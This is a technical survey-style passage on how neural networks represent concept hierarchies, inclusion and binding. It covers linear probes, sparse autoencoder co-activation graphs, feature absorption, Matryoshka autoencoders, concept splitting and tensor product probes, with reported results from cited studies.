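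Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones, using the activations at the end of 2,604 sentences of the form "*x* is a *c*" or "*x* is not a *c*". The hardest false statements were near misses such as "*S₃* is an abelian group", where the object belongs to a more general structure but not to the one named. Gangloff tested the probe on each structure after training it only on statements about other structures. Its AUC for telling near misses from true statements was about 0.85 in R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 in R1-Qwen-32B.

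Word counts could not explain this result, since a probe trained on them reached only 0.20 in the same test. The object alone was not enough either, because the AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.43 when Gangloff averaged away the information about the structure. The probe therefore responds to the combination of object and structure, but it does so by detecting whether the model treats a statement as true, which is different from finding the relation in the two concepts' own vectors. The statements also paired objects with structures, whereas a direct test of inclusion would compare statements about two structures, such as "every field is a ring" and "every ring is a field".

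Ordinary concept vectors failed to show whether an object belongs to a concept. Texts about *S₃* scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers did, probably because *S₃* is the standard example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it discuss commutativity. The vectors also gave nearly the same score to "the integers are a field" and "the integers are not a field".

Gangloff then redefined the vector. The new version uses questions such as "Is *S₃* an abelian group?" and takes the activations at the end of the object's name, before the question mentions the structure. The vector is the average activation for objects that belong to the structure minus the average for objects that don't. The table shows how well each kind of vector separated members of a structure from other objects in the same field of mathematics. For the new vector, each object was scored with a version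 computed without it.

| Model and test | Ordinary concept vector (AUC) | Question vector (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, questions | 0.45–0.49 | 0.84–0.87 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, texts about the object | 0.48–0.61 | 0.85–0.89 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.82–0.89 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, texts about the object | 0.54–0.59 | 0.73–0.89 |

The earlier failure came from the choice of texts, token and comparison set, not from using a difference of means, since the new vector is also a difference of means. The experiment doesn't show which of these choices mattered most. Gangloff also set six harder tests, each with two objects from a general structure, only one of which belonged to the more specific structure. On texts about the objects, the question vector got at most two of the six right. It captures much of membership in a structure but often fails to distinguish a structure from its parent,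 which is where the direction of inclusion matters most.

### Learning a map from child to parent

An analyst can learn a transformation that takes the narrower concept to the broader one, instead of comparing two vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach, called Linear Hierarchical Encoding, on places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics.

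For the phrase "Tokyo is part of", the method approximates how a small change to the activations for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer changes those for "Japan" at a later one. It averages these approximations over many examples to get a transformation made up of a matrix and a constant. It then inverts this transformation to find a direction among the child activations for each parent, such as "part of Japan" for Japan. For a new child, it predicts the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's activations.

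Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the language model could already identify in a multiple-choice test. They fitted the transformations on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. They also tried to change the model's answer by subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new parent's. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B.

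| Method | Correct parent predicted | Answer changed to the new parent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 75% | 56% |
| Support vector machine | 55% | 35% |
| Average of the children's activations | 40% | 16% |

Random directions of the same length changed the answer in only 0.14% of cases, so the learned directions do affect the model's output. But finding the right parent didn't guarantee that the method could change the answer. In Qwen3 14B, it found the right parent for 80% of organisms but changed the answer for only 12%.

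There was also no single transformation for "belongs to". One transformation for all five domains still predicted 66% of the parents in Llama 3.1 8B, but changed only 36% of the answers. Transformations learned in one domain often failed to change answers in another.

One experiment changed a concept's direct parent and tested whether the higher levels changed to match. For example, changing Tokyo's parent from Japan to France should change its region to Western Europe and its continent to Europe. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, the new answer ranked above the old one in 30% of cases for the direct parent, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent. With a support vector machine, the figures were 14%, 33% and 37%. When the new parent was in the same region, such as China instead of Japan, the higher levels stayed correct in 85% of cases.

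These results show that the edits carry information about more than one level. They do not show that the model infers the continent from the new country, since the continent changed more than twice as often as the country did. The direction for "France" may instead contain a strong "Europe" component. Sakata and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that a change passes from one level to the next.

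The analyst has to know in advance which concept is the parent, since the method uses pairs labelled as child and parent and a prompt that states the relation. Shuffling the parents reduced accuracy to below 2%, but the shuffled parents came from the same level of the hierarchy. This control therefore tests whether the method finds the right parent, not whether it can tell a parent from a child. The pairs also mix inclusion (every whale is a mammal) with part-whole relations (Tokyo is part of Japan). Finally, the method assumes that each concept has only one parent, but a mathematical field is both an integral domain and a division ring.

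### Comparing lists of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines concepts by their attributes. If "eagle" has all the attributes that define "bird" and also the attribute of hunting, it covers fewer things than "bird" does. Each attribute is a direction in activation space with a threshold that separates the side that has the attribute from the side that lacks it. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding an attribute can shrink the region but never enlarge it, so the "eagle" region lies inside the "bird" region. This relation is asymmetric, unlike the angle between two vectors. Ordering concepts by inclusion produces a lattice, in which any two concepts have a most general concept that both include and a most specific concept that includes both.

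Real activations don't have such clean boundaries, so Xiong uses a graded score. Each concept gets a profile of its strengths on all the attributes, scaled to length 1. The score for "A is included in B" is

*Σ w(bₘ) · σ(aₘ) ÷ Σ w(bₘ)*

*aₘ* and *bₘ* are the strengths of concepts A and B on attribute *m*. The function *σ* converts A's strength to a number between 0 and 1, and the weight *w(bₘ)* = log(1 + *e*^*bₘ*) is larger for attributes that are strong in B. The score is therefore high if A has the attributes that are strong in B.

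Suppose the attributes are "has feathers" and "hunts", with "bird" at (1, 0) and "eagle" at (0.71, 0.71). These are the earlier vectors *p* and *c* scaled to length 1. The right-angle test gave the same result for them in both orders. Xiong's score is 0.67 for "eagles are birds" and 0.62 for "birds are eagles". The score can distinguish the two claims because the axes now have a meaning. But it is not a true degree of inclusion, since "birds are birds" gets 0.65, less than "eagles are birds".

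Xiong tested the approach in three language models on five WordNet domains: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. Xiong used GPT-4o to choose the attributes and label which objects had them. Linear directions recovered these labels well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, as a percentage) of up to 83.2. The table shows F1 for inclusion in two domains. The comparison method used simpler attribute directions based on averages.

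| Model and domain | Xiong's method | Averages | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, animals | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plants | 70.4 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 7B, animals | 75.1 | 63.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 7B, plants | 71.4 | 60.9 | 49.5 |
| Mistral 7B, animals | 72.1 | 64.9 | 49.3 |
| Mistral 7B, plants | 57.1 | 60.5 | 48.2 |

The method beat averages in every case except plants in Mistral 7B. This is reasonable evidence that the activations contain information about attributes that help predict inclusion. However, some of that information came from GPT-4o's labels, which Xiong used to fit the directions. Applying the same score directly to GPT-4o's table of attributes would show how much the activations add.

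Xiong also tried to combine concepts upwards, which should find the most specific category that contains both. For "dog" and "wolf", the top results included "predator", "canine" and "animal". Combining concepts downwards should find things that are both, but for "horse" and "zebra" the top results were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. The method ranked the correct WordNet categories higher than the simpler methods did for both operations, but results like those for "horse" and "zebra" seem to reflect similarity more than intersection.

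Linear Hierarchical Encoding needs labelled pairs of child and parent concepts. Xiong's method needs a table of attributes and can then score a pair in either order, so it is the better candidate for discovering which of two concepts includes the other. But an F1 score combines mistakes about direction with mistakes about whether two concepts are related. A stricter test would take pairs known to be related, score both orders, and count how often the correct order scores better, as Gangloff's directionality measure does.

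## Hierarchies among automatically discovered concepts

A sparse autoencoder returns thousands of features in no meaningful order, without labelled parent-child pairs or a table of attributes. The analyst has to find out what each feature means, which features are related, and which of two related features is more general. Even a fairly small dictionary of 6,144 features contains almost 19 million pairs.

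Most sparse features are inactive on any one input, which makes it useful to measure how often one feature is active when another is. Unlike cosine similarity, this frequency depends on the order of the two features.

### Counting which features are active together

If every dog is an animal, a feature for "animal" should be active whenever a feature for "dog" is, but not the reverse. A co-activation graph applies this rule to all the features. The analyst draws an arrow from feature *u* to feature *v* if *u* is nearly always active when *v* is, which makes *u* the parent and *v* the child. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, give more weight to inputs on which the child is strongly active:

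*C(u, v) = total strength of v on inputs where u is also active ÷ total strength of v on all inputs*

Suppose three features have these strengths on seven photographs.

| Photograph | Tennis | Tennis racket | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The strengths of "tennis racket" add up to 10, of which 9 come from photographs where "tennis" is also active, so *C*(tennis, racket) is 0.9. In the other direction, the strengths of "tennis" add up to 20, of which 10 come from photographs where "tennis racket" is also active, so *C*(racket, tennis) is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the graph has one arrow, from "tennis" to "tennis racket". Without the weights, *C*(tennis, racket) would be 0.75, because "tennis" is active in three of the four racket photographs, and the graph would not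 have this arrow.

An arrow shows that two features occur together asymmetrically, which doesn't mean that one concept includes the other. If every cow in the data stands in a field, the graph will have an arrow from "field" to "cow". A feature that is active on nearly every input becomes a parent of almost every other feature, and a feature that is rarely active gives unreliable ratios. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores features that are active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images and drops any feature whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary. It also removes redundant arrows, such as a direct arrow from "sport" to "tennis racket" when "sport" already leads to "tennis" and "tennis" to "tennis racket".

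### Feature absorption

A co-activation graph works only if the parent stays active when the child is active, but sparse autoencoder training discourages this. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features (some versions limit the number of active features instead). In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that the penalty can keep a general feature inactive whenever a more specific one is active. They called this feature absorption.

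Suppose tennis shifts a layer's activations by (1, 0), and a racket, which appears only in tennis pictures, adds (0, 1). A picture with a racket is then at (1, 1), which the autoencoder can represent in two ways.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary vector for "tennis" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dictionary vector for "tennis racket" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Strength of "tennis" on a racket picture | 1 | 0 |
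| Strength of "tennis racket" on a racket picture | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for a racket picture | 2 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct every picture perfectly, but absorption halves the penalty on racket pictures. (If training keeps every dictionary vector at length 1, as it often does, the penalty falls only from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.) With absorption, the "tennis" feature does not activate on any racket picture, so *C*(tennis, racket) is 0 and the arrow disappears, even though the relation between the two concepts has no exceptions. An analyst who looks only at the pictures that activate "tennis" most strongly would not notice that the racket pictures are missing.

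Absorption can also be partial. If a picture contains an amount *t* of tennis and an amount *r* of racket, the strength of the "tennis" feature is *t* − *δr*, where *δ* runs from 0 for separate features to 1 for full absorption. The dictionary vector for "tennis racket" is (*δ*, 1), which makes up exactly what "tennis" loses. Chanin and colleagues proved that the reconstruction stays perfect for every *δ* when each concept is simply present or absent, while the average penalty is

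*share of pictures with tennis only + (2 − δ) × share of pictures with a racket*

Every increase in *δ* therefore lowers the loss. If 20% of pictures show tennis without a racket and 5% show a racket, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed solution. When the same features occurred independently, it recovered them all correctly.

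The title of their paper comes from experiments on spelling, where it is easy to check which words belong to a concept. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on words that start with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general feature.

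Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds trained by other researchers, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. The true rates are probably higher than the measured ones, because a case counted only if the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature had by far the largest effect.

Absorption is visible in the dictionary's vectors. The vector for "tennis racket", (1, 1), contains all of the vector for "tennis", (1, 0), so the pair passes the right-angle test for inclusion. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use absorption to recover hierarchies, but did not try it.

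### Changing how the autoencoder learns

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss. Their autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the features in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activations several times, using more of the dictionary each time:

*loss = error with the first 2,048 features + error with the first 6,144 + … + error with all 65,536*

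Suppose "tennis" is among the first 2,048 features and "tennis racket" comes later. If "tennis" is inactive on a racket picture at (1, 1), the first group reconstructs it as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If "tennis" is active, the error is 1, so training keeps it active. The absorbed vector (1, 1) then no longer works for "tennis racket", because adding it to the "tennis" vector (1, 0) gives (2, 1). The later feature does best by representing only what a racket adds, (0, 1).

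In Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder. It used one feature for each first letter, while the standard autoencoder spread the same information over three. But it explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

The nested loss protects a general feature only from features in later groups. If "tennis" and "tennis racket" are both among the first 2,048 features, absorption still lowers the penalty. The order of the groups also doesn't show which later feature belongs under which earlier one, so the analyst still needs a co-activation graph or something similar. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the same features may not appear in another training run or at another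 level of sparsity.

A standard autoencoder calculates the strengths of all its features in one pass. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses matching pursuit to choose features one at a time. It picks the feature that best matches the activations, subtracts that feature's contribution, and then picks the best match for what is left. If it picks "tennis" first for a picture at (1, 1), what remains is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the "tennis" vector, so the next feature has to capture something that "tennis" did not.

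Costa and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 concepts. Eleven were top-level, and three of those had three children each. Standard autoencoders merged the children with their parents. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but made siblings' vectors more opposed than they should have been. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the similarity between siblings, unless the siblings overlapped heavily. The data suited matching pursuit because parents and children were at right angles by design. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse on concepts without such a structure.

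### Testing the resulting hierarchies

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a hierarchy and a measure for each, while most papers on hierarchical autoencoders illustrate their results with a few good examples.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a clear meaning | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of arrows for which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
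| Siblings are related | Average similarity between the siblings' most typical images |
| An active child implies an active parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | How often this holds when both are active |
| A parent usually appears with one of its children | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and child get stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and its strongest child's, when a child is active |

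The measures need no labels. Grandien and colleagues checked the specificity and sibling measures on ImageNet, a photograph collection with a known hierarchy of classes. The child was more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs. But their idea of a hierarchy is broader than inclusion. It covers both "tennis is a sport" and "a tennis racket is one aspect of tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis.

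Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of autoencoder on the activations of three models: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images alone) and Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. For Gemma, they used the image-patch activations from layer 26 of the language model's 35. The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. The researchers built these graphs from co-activation with a threshold of 0.9, except for the imposed hierarchy, which comes with its own graph.

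| Autoencoder | Features in the graph | Arrows | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Separate groups with different sparsity | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Imposed hierarchy | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |
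| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies were shallow, with nearly all their features on two levels. The standard autoencoder already did fairly well on meaning, since children were usually more specific than their parents and siblings were related. It did badly on the measures of strength, and its parents were seldom active with any of their children. Every graph built with the threshold scores well on the requirement that a parent be active whenever its child is, because the threshold excludes most pairs that violate this requirement, including pairs lost to absorption.

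The Matryoshka autoencoder with nested sparsity gave the best results overall. It uses the whole dictionary every time but has to reconstruct the activations from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. Its features were specific, and parents were active together with their children more often. The version with nested dictionary sizes, which Bussmann and colleagues had found very effective against absorption, learned mostly abstract features here. Its children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance.

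Nested sparsity produces deeper hierarchies, but some of the deeper levels may consist of near-duplicates rather than finer distinctions. Second-level features were clearly more specific than their first-level parents, but features below that were hardly more specific than theirs. About 1,700 features were also active on largely the same images as one of their siblings: more than half of the images that activated either feature activated both.

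One of these hierarchies has a "pool" feature with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from captions, in which swimming pools and pool tables share the word "pool". The hierarchy correctly describes how CLIP groups these images, but swimming pools and billiard tables are not kinds of the same thing. In another example, "birds" includes angels, and "chicken" has roosters, hens and eggs as children.

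The imposed hierarchy failed in a different way. This autoencoder has 361 parent features with 16 children each, and its design guarantees that a child is active only when its parent is. Yet the children were almost never more specific than their parents, because the images that activated a child usually had nothing recognizable in common. In one example, the parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either.

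Matching pursuit, which did best on the artificial data, produced no graph for CLIP. On Gemma 4 it produced a single parent with its children, and only in two of three training runs. Grandien and colleagues suggest that once the autoencoder has subtracted one feature, it is less likely to choose a similar one, so parents and children are rarely active together. This is compatible with the results of Costa and colleagues, who compared dictionary vectors with the true ones instead of counting co-activation. Poor reconstruction does not explain the missing CLIP graph, since matching pursuit left only 6% of the variation in CLIP's activations unexplained, compared with 11% to 14% for the others. But when Grandien and colleagues drew the arrows using a measure of similarity instead of co-activation, the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of pairs. So far there is no evidence that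 matching pursuit finds meaningful hierarchies in CLIP.

### Soft absorption

Even when parent and child were both active, a stronger child often went with a weaker parent. Grandien and colleagues call this "soft" absorption. The formula *t* − *δr* shows how it can arise. If a picture contains an amount of tennis *t* = 1 and *δ* is 0.5, the strength of the "tennis" feature is 0.75 when the amount of racket *r* is 0.5, and 0.25 when *r* is 1.5. The feature is active in both cases, so the co-activation graph still has its arrow, but the feature's strength no longer shows how much tennis is in the picture. Chanin and colleagues had already produced a similar effect in artificial data by letting the strength of the general concept vary, and the general feature fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific concept was present.

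The average correlation between the strengths of parents and children was positive for every kind of autoencoder that produced a graph, but each kind also had many parents whose correlation was negative. A negative correlation doesn't prove absorption, because the content of the pictures can also cause it. For example, a close-up of a racket shows more of the racket and less of the game. Artificial pictures in which only the racket varies would give stronger evidence.

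The main trends were similar for all three models, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the training method is at fault rather than the models' activations. They suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent hierarchies might be more useful than a sparser one without them. The graphs also had similar sizes and depths in all three training runs, but this is limited evidence of stability because graphs of the same size can contain different features and arrows.

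### A hierarchy over image patches

Wittenmayer and colleagues developed their co-activation formula for the Concept Foundation Model (CFM), which adds a Matryoshka autoencoder with 8,192 features to CLIP. They apply the autoencoder to each small patch of an image, and an average of 12 features are active per patch. A cow and the field behind it mostly occupy different patches, so counting patches instead of images should remove many false links in the hierarchy. Counting patches does not separate kinds from parts, though. "Leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" can both be children of "turtle", because a patch that shows a shell also shows part of a turtle.

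CFM also uses the hierarchy to name the features. For a top-level feature, it chooses the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the feature's dictionary vector. This works badly for more specific features, because in a Matryoshka autoencoder each of these represents only what it adds to the more general ones. CFM therefore adds the parents' vectors to the child's before looking for a word. In the tennis example, the vector (0, 1) has no obvious name, but adding (1, 0) gives (1, 1), the vector for a tennis picture with a racket.

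In a survey with about 1,000 features and five people per feature, Wittenmayer and colleagues found that people rated more than half of the features as mostly or completely consistent, and most pairs of parent and child as mostly or fully related. But relatedness is symmetric, so these ratings can't show whether the arrows between concepts point the right way. To test the direction, the researchers showed a language model, GPT-5.5, five images for each feature in a pair. It agreed with the arrow in 79.79% of cases, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Still, about one arrow in five may be wrong, even though the test covered only features that were consistent and related.

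A simple classifier trained on CFM's features reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one trained directly on CLIP, so the features keep most of the information needed for classification. The result doesn't test the hierarchy, because the classifier uses the features' strengths, not the arrows between them.

### Splitting labelled concepts

The direction is easier to establish if people label the general concepts and the autoencoder finds only finer ones within them. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, call this Concept Splitting. They train a concept embedding model, which learns a vector for each labelled concept, on a coarse label such as "contains vegetables". They then collect the "vegetables" vectors for the images in which the model detects vegetables and train a sparse autoencoder on those alone. Its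 features become new concepts, such as "contains onions". They do the same for the images without vegetables.

This avoids absorption of the parent because the autoencoder receives only images with vegetables, and "vegetables" is not one of the features that the sparsity penalty can suppress. But the method counts every new concept as a child of "vegetables" because it searched within that category, not because it discovered that onions are vegetables. A chopping board that often appears with vegetables could therefore become a child too.

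Hill and colleagues then train a hierarchical concept embedding model on the old and new labels. It builds the vector for "vegetables" from the vectors for its sub-concepts, and calculates the probability of "vegetables" as

*½ × (highest probability among its sub-concepts + 1 − highest probability among the sub-concepts of its absence)*

If "onions" has a probability of 0.8 and the most likely sub-concept of "no vegetables" has 0.1, the result is 0.85. When a person corrects "onions" to present, the model also sets "vegetables" to present.

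The researchers tested the new concepts by comparing them with labels held back during training. As a control, they used the same hierarchical model without the labels from Concept Splitting.

| Dataset | AUROC with Concept Splitting | AUROC of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Simple shapes | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Birds | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Animals | 0.88 | 0.73 |
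| Computer-generated kitchens | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Concept Splitting beat the control on every dataset. But the scores make the method look better than it is, because Hill and colleagues evaluated only the new concepts that matched a held-back label with an AUROC above 0.7.

ImageNet has no labels of this kind, so 20 people judged whether each sub-concept was an example of its parent, using names chosen automatically with CLIP. The order of the two concepts matters in this question, unlike in a rating of relatedness. People answered "yes" in 60.6% of cases and "they are the same" in another 7.3%, a total of 67.9%, compared with 4.0% for random words. Random words are an easy control, though. Words that are related to the parent but not examples of it, such as "kitchen" for "vegetables", would test whether the method finds inclusion or only association. People also agreed that an image showed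 the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images.

The hierarchical model was at most two percentage points less accurate than an ordinary concept embedding model on each of the six datasets. On the bird and kitchen datasets, correcting the new concepts raised accuracy more in the hierarchical model than in an ordinary one trained on the same concepts without the hierarchy. Some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

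*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) added a second discovered level, so that "apple" can have "red apple" as a child. It replaced the ordinary sparse autoencoder with one in which a lower-level feature can be active only if its parent is. This design was inspired by the imposed hierarchy that did badly on CLIP. On computer-generated kitchens, the average AUROC was 0.80 for sub-concepts and 0.79 for the level below. Most of the held-back labels at the lowest level had a match in every training run. The researchers deliberately included varieties of each ingredient in these pictures, which makes them an easier test than ordinary photographs. The evaluation again leaves out features that match no label, which would include most incoherent children, the main problem that Grandien and colleagues found with the imposed hierarchy.

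## Which property belongs to which object

A picture of a striped triangle beside a plain square contains the same concepts as a picture of a plain triangle beside a striped square, so a list of the concepts present doesn't distinguish them. The list omits binding, the link between a property and the object that has it. Spatial arrangement is a similar problem, since a cat on a person and a person on a cat involve the same two concepts. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) calls the list view a "bag of features" and argues that a catalogue of feature vectors is incomplete without an account of how networks combine them into relations.

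### Why adding more vectors is a poor solution

Separate TCAV scores have the same weakness as the list. Suppose two networks have a class "striped triangle". One checks that the triangle itself is striped, while the other only checks that the picture contains stripes and a triangle. On pictures of striped triangles, "striped" and "triangle" could each get a TCAV score of 1 in both networks. Measuring the joint effect of the two concepts would not distinguish the networks, because both need both concepts. A picture of a plain triangle beside a striped square would reveal the difference.

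The obvious solution is to fit a new vector for "striped triangle", but this takes one vector per combination. Eight colours and eight shapes make 64 combinations, and eight textures raise the number to 512, although there are only 24 properties. (A vector for "stripes on the left" helps only if the analyst already knows where the triangle is.)

If the comparison pictures are random, a classifier can succeed by adding up the evidence for stripes and the evidence for triangles. Its vector may then respond as strongly to a plain triangle beside a striped square as to a striped triangle beside a plain square. To prevent this, the analyst has to include plain triangles beside striped squares in the comparison set. Even then, the vector works only if the layer contains information about which shape is striped. If a picture's activations were the sum of the vectors for "striped", "plain", "triangle"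 and "square", the two pictures would have identical activations and no classifier could separate them.

### How much information about binding networks contain

CLIP, which matches images with text, often seems to lack information about which property belongs to which object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested it on pictures of two objects. Each picture came with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "a blue square and an orange triangle" for an orange square and a blue triangle. On three collections of pictures, CLIP chose the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

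Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each object, such as one that predicts the colour of the cube from CLIP's vector for the whole image. These probes were 95% to 99% accurate on new pictures. Guessing among eight colours would be about 12% accurate, but a probe that detected only which two colours were present could reach 50% without linking either colour to an object. A better control is a network they trained to recognize attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on its image vectors reached 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP on the same kind of pictures.

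CLIP's image vectors therefore contain information about binding, but the comparison with captions doesn't use it. Multiplying the caption vectors by a single learned matrix raised matching accuracy to between 94% and 97%. The accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% in pictures with two objects to about 60% in pictures with many.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, studied a much more crowded case. Each picture had six colours and six shapes, and showed 18 of the 36 possible combinations. Knowing which colours and shapes are present still leaves about 33 bits of uncertainty about which objects are there, as much as in 33 coin flips. They measured how much of this uncertainty different probes could remove using the activations of DINOv2. DINOv2 divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole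 picture.

| Probe | Vectors used | Uncertainty about binding removed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, which also uses products of two activations | Summary | 37.9% |
| Deep neural network | Summary | 42.4% |
| Attention, which learns where to look | Patches | 94.1% |

The figure for the linear probe is probably too low, because Huang and colleagues isolated binding by subtracting the information about colours and shapes that a quadratic probe could extract. Subtracting only what a linear probe could extract gives about 9%, which is still far below 37.9%. An ordinary concept vector, which is a linear probe, would therefore miss most of the binding information in the summary vector. The high score for patches is less surprising, because each object mostly has its own patches. The probe nearly always picked out the right object, and its colour and shape could then be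 extracted from the same place. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, none of these results shows that the model uses the information.

Another quadratic probe built its score for each object from a colour part and a shape part, so "red square" and "red circle" shared a part for "red". It had a sixth as many parameters as the unrestricted quadratic probe. The unrestricted probe made 63.0% fewer errors than always answering "absent", and the probe with shared parts made 57.7% fewer. Shared parts can therefore account for most of the unrestricted probe's reduction in errors.

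### Tensor products

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a general way to build combinations from shared parts. Suppose the vectors for "triangle" and "square" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those for "striped" and "plain" are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of the "striped" vector by every entry of the "triangle" vector binds the two and gives a table of four numbers. The table for a picture is the sum of the tables for its objects.

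| Row of the table | Striped triangle, plain square | Plain triangle, striped square |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Square | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Sum of the rows | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The two pictures have different tables, but summing the rows gives the same list of textures for both. To find out whether the triangle is striped, one multiplies the table by the vector for "triangle" on one side and the vector for "striped" on the other. The result is 1 for the first picture and 0 for the second.

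*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for this kind of structure in a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model saw only lists of moves, yet earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the whole board from its activations. Each of the 64 squares has one of three states, which the paper calls "colours": empty, occupied by the player whose turn it is, or occupied by the opponent. The linear probes therefore use 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, and the list of directions doesn't show any relation between "D3 is empty" and "D4 is empty".

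Their tensor product probe works in three steps:

1. A learned linear map turns the model's 512 activations into a table *B* with 52 rows and 2 columns.
2. Each square has a learned vector *r* of 52 numbers, and each colour has a learned vector *f* of 2 numbers. These vectors stay the same for every board.
3. The score for a colour on a square is *r · (Bf)*, and the probe predicts the colour with the highest score.

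Two numbers are enough for three colours because only the differences between the three scores affect the prediction. The probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy in predicting the board, with 58% as many parameters.

For a fixed square and colour, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the shared parts imply an ordinary direction for each of the 192 square-colour pairs. Lee and colleagues compared these directions with the separately trained linear probes. When each square's vector had 64 numbers, the cosine similarities were close to 1 for every pair. This match is uninformative because 64 numbers are enough to store each square's directions in a separate slot. With 56 numbers, the squares had to share slots, and the similarities were still high.

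Lee and colleagues checked whether the 192 directions contained a lot of redundancy that any compression could remove. They compressed the linear probes with singular value decomposition, a standard method that doesn't rely on assumptions about squares or colours. With as many parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed version reached only 85% accuracy. It needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%.

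This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of shared parts. The tensor product probe was trained at its final size, whereas the linear probes were compressed after training. The gap is also smaller when measured by the number of directions each method reads from the activations, which is 52 × 2 = 104 for the tensor product probe and 120 for the compressed linear one. Sharing between squares accounts only for the drop from 128 directions to 104, because any probe could go from 192 to 128 by using two directions per square instead of three.

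The square vectors themselves are better evidence of structure. The probe had no information about which squares were adjacent, yet about 60% of the nearest neighbours among its square vectors were adjacent on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% in a control that replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the positions that occur in real games, but much of it comes from the model.

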